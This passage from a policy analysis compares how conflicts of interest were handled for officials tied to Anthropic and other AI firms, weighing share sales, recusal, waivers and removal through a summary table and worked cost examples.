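| Christiano | Former Anthropic trustee, with friends at the company | Had left the trust; one-year rule on Anthropic matters | Anthropic had announced his trusteeship | Took the post despite reported staff objections |
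| Sacks | With his firm, over 400 investments linked to AI | Sold some holdings and received two waivers | White House memos published | Left the adviser's post after 14 months but kept influence |
| Burns | Former Anthropic researcher | Reportedly gave up his shares; then removal | Department gave only a general explanation | Out within days |
| Hogarth | Shares in Anthropic and other AI companies | Sale at a fixed price, with some recusal | Terms published, but not the sums | Led the institute |
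| Clifford | Anthropic executive while chairing ARIA | Recusal, then resignation | ARIA described the safeguards; Onwurah asked for the full assessments | Plan collapsed after five days |
| Sunak | Anthropic adviser after leaving office | Two-year limits on lobbying and advice | Conditions published in full | Took the job |

Hogarth's sale of his shares did not deprive the government of his expertise. But selling can be very costly for the official. A researcher who gave up $1 million of Anthropic shares in February 2026 to join the government would have missed a gain of about $2 million by the November listing, probably several times her government pay over the same period.

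Recusal can keep officials out of the work they know most about. Suppose an office tests 20 models a year, four of them from its new director's former employer. If the one-year rule applies, she misses a fifth of the tests, all on the company she knows best. She can still hire the testers and choose the methods, so she keeps some influence over the results. For a chair like Clifford, whose agency funds AI research across its work, recusal could affect so many decisions that the public would get much less for his salary.

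A waiver lets the government keep an official's expertise and costs the official no money, but it leaves the conflict in place, as it did with Sacks's remaining investments. The public also has to trust whoever signed the waiver, and in Sacks's case that person worked for the same president he did.

Burns's removal deprived the government of his knowledge and may discourage others from joining. A lab researcher considering a government job now has to consider that she might sell her shares, pay the tax and still lose the post within a week. Congress could reduce the financial risk by extending the tax relief to shares from employee options, but ethics rules cannot protect her if the White House dislikes her former employer.
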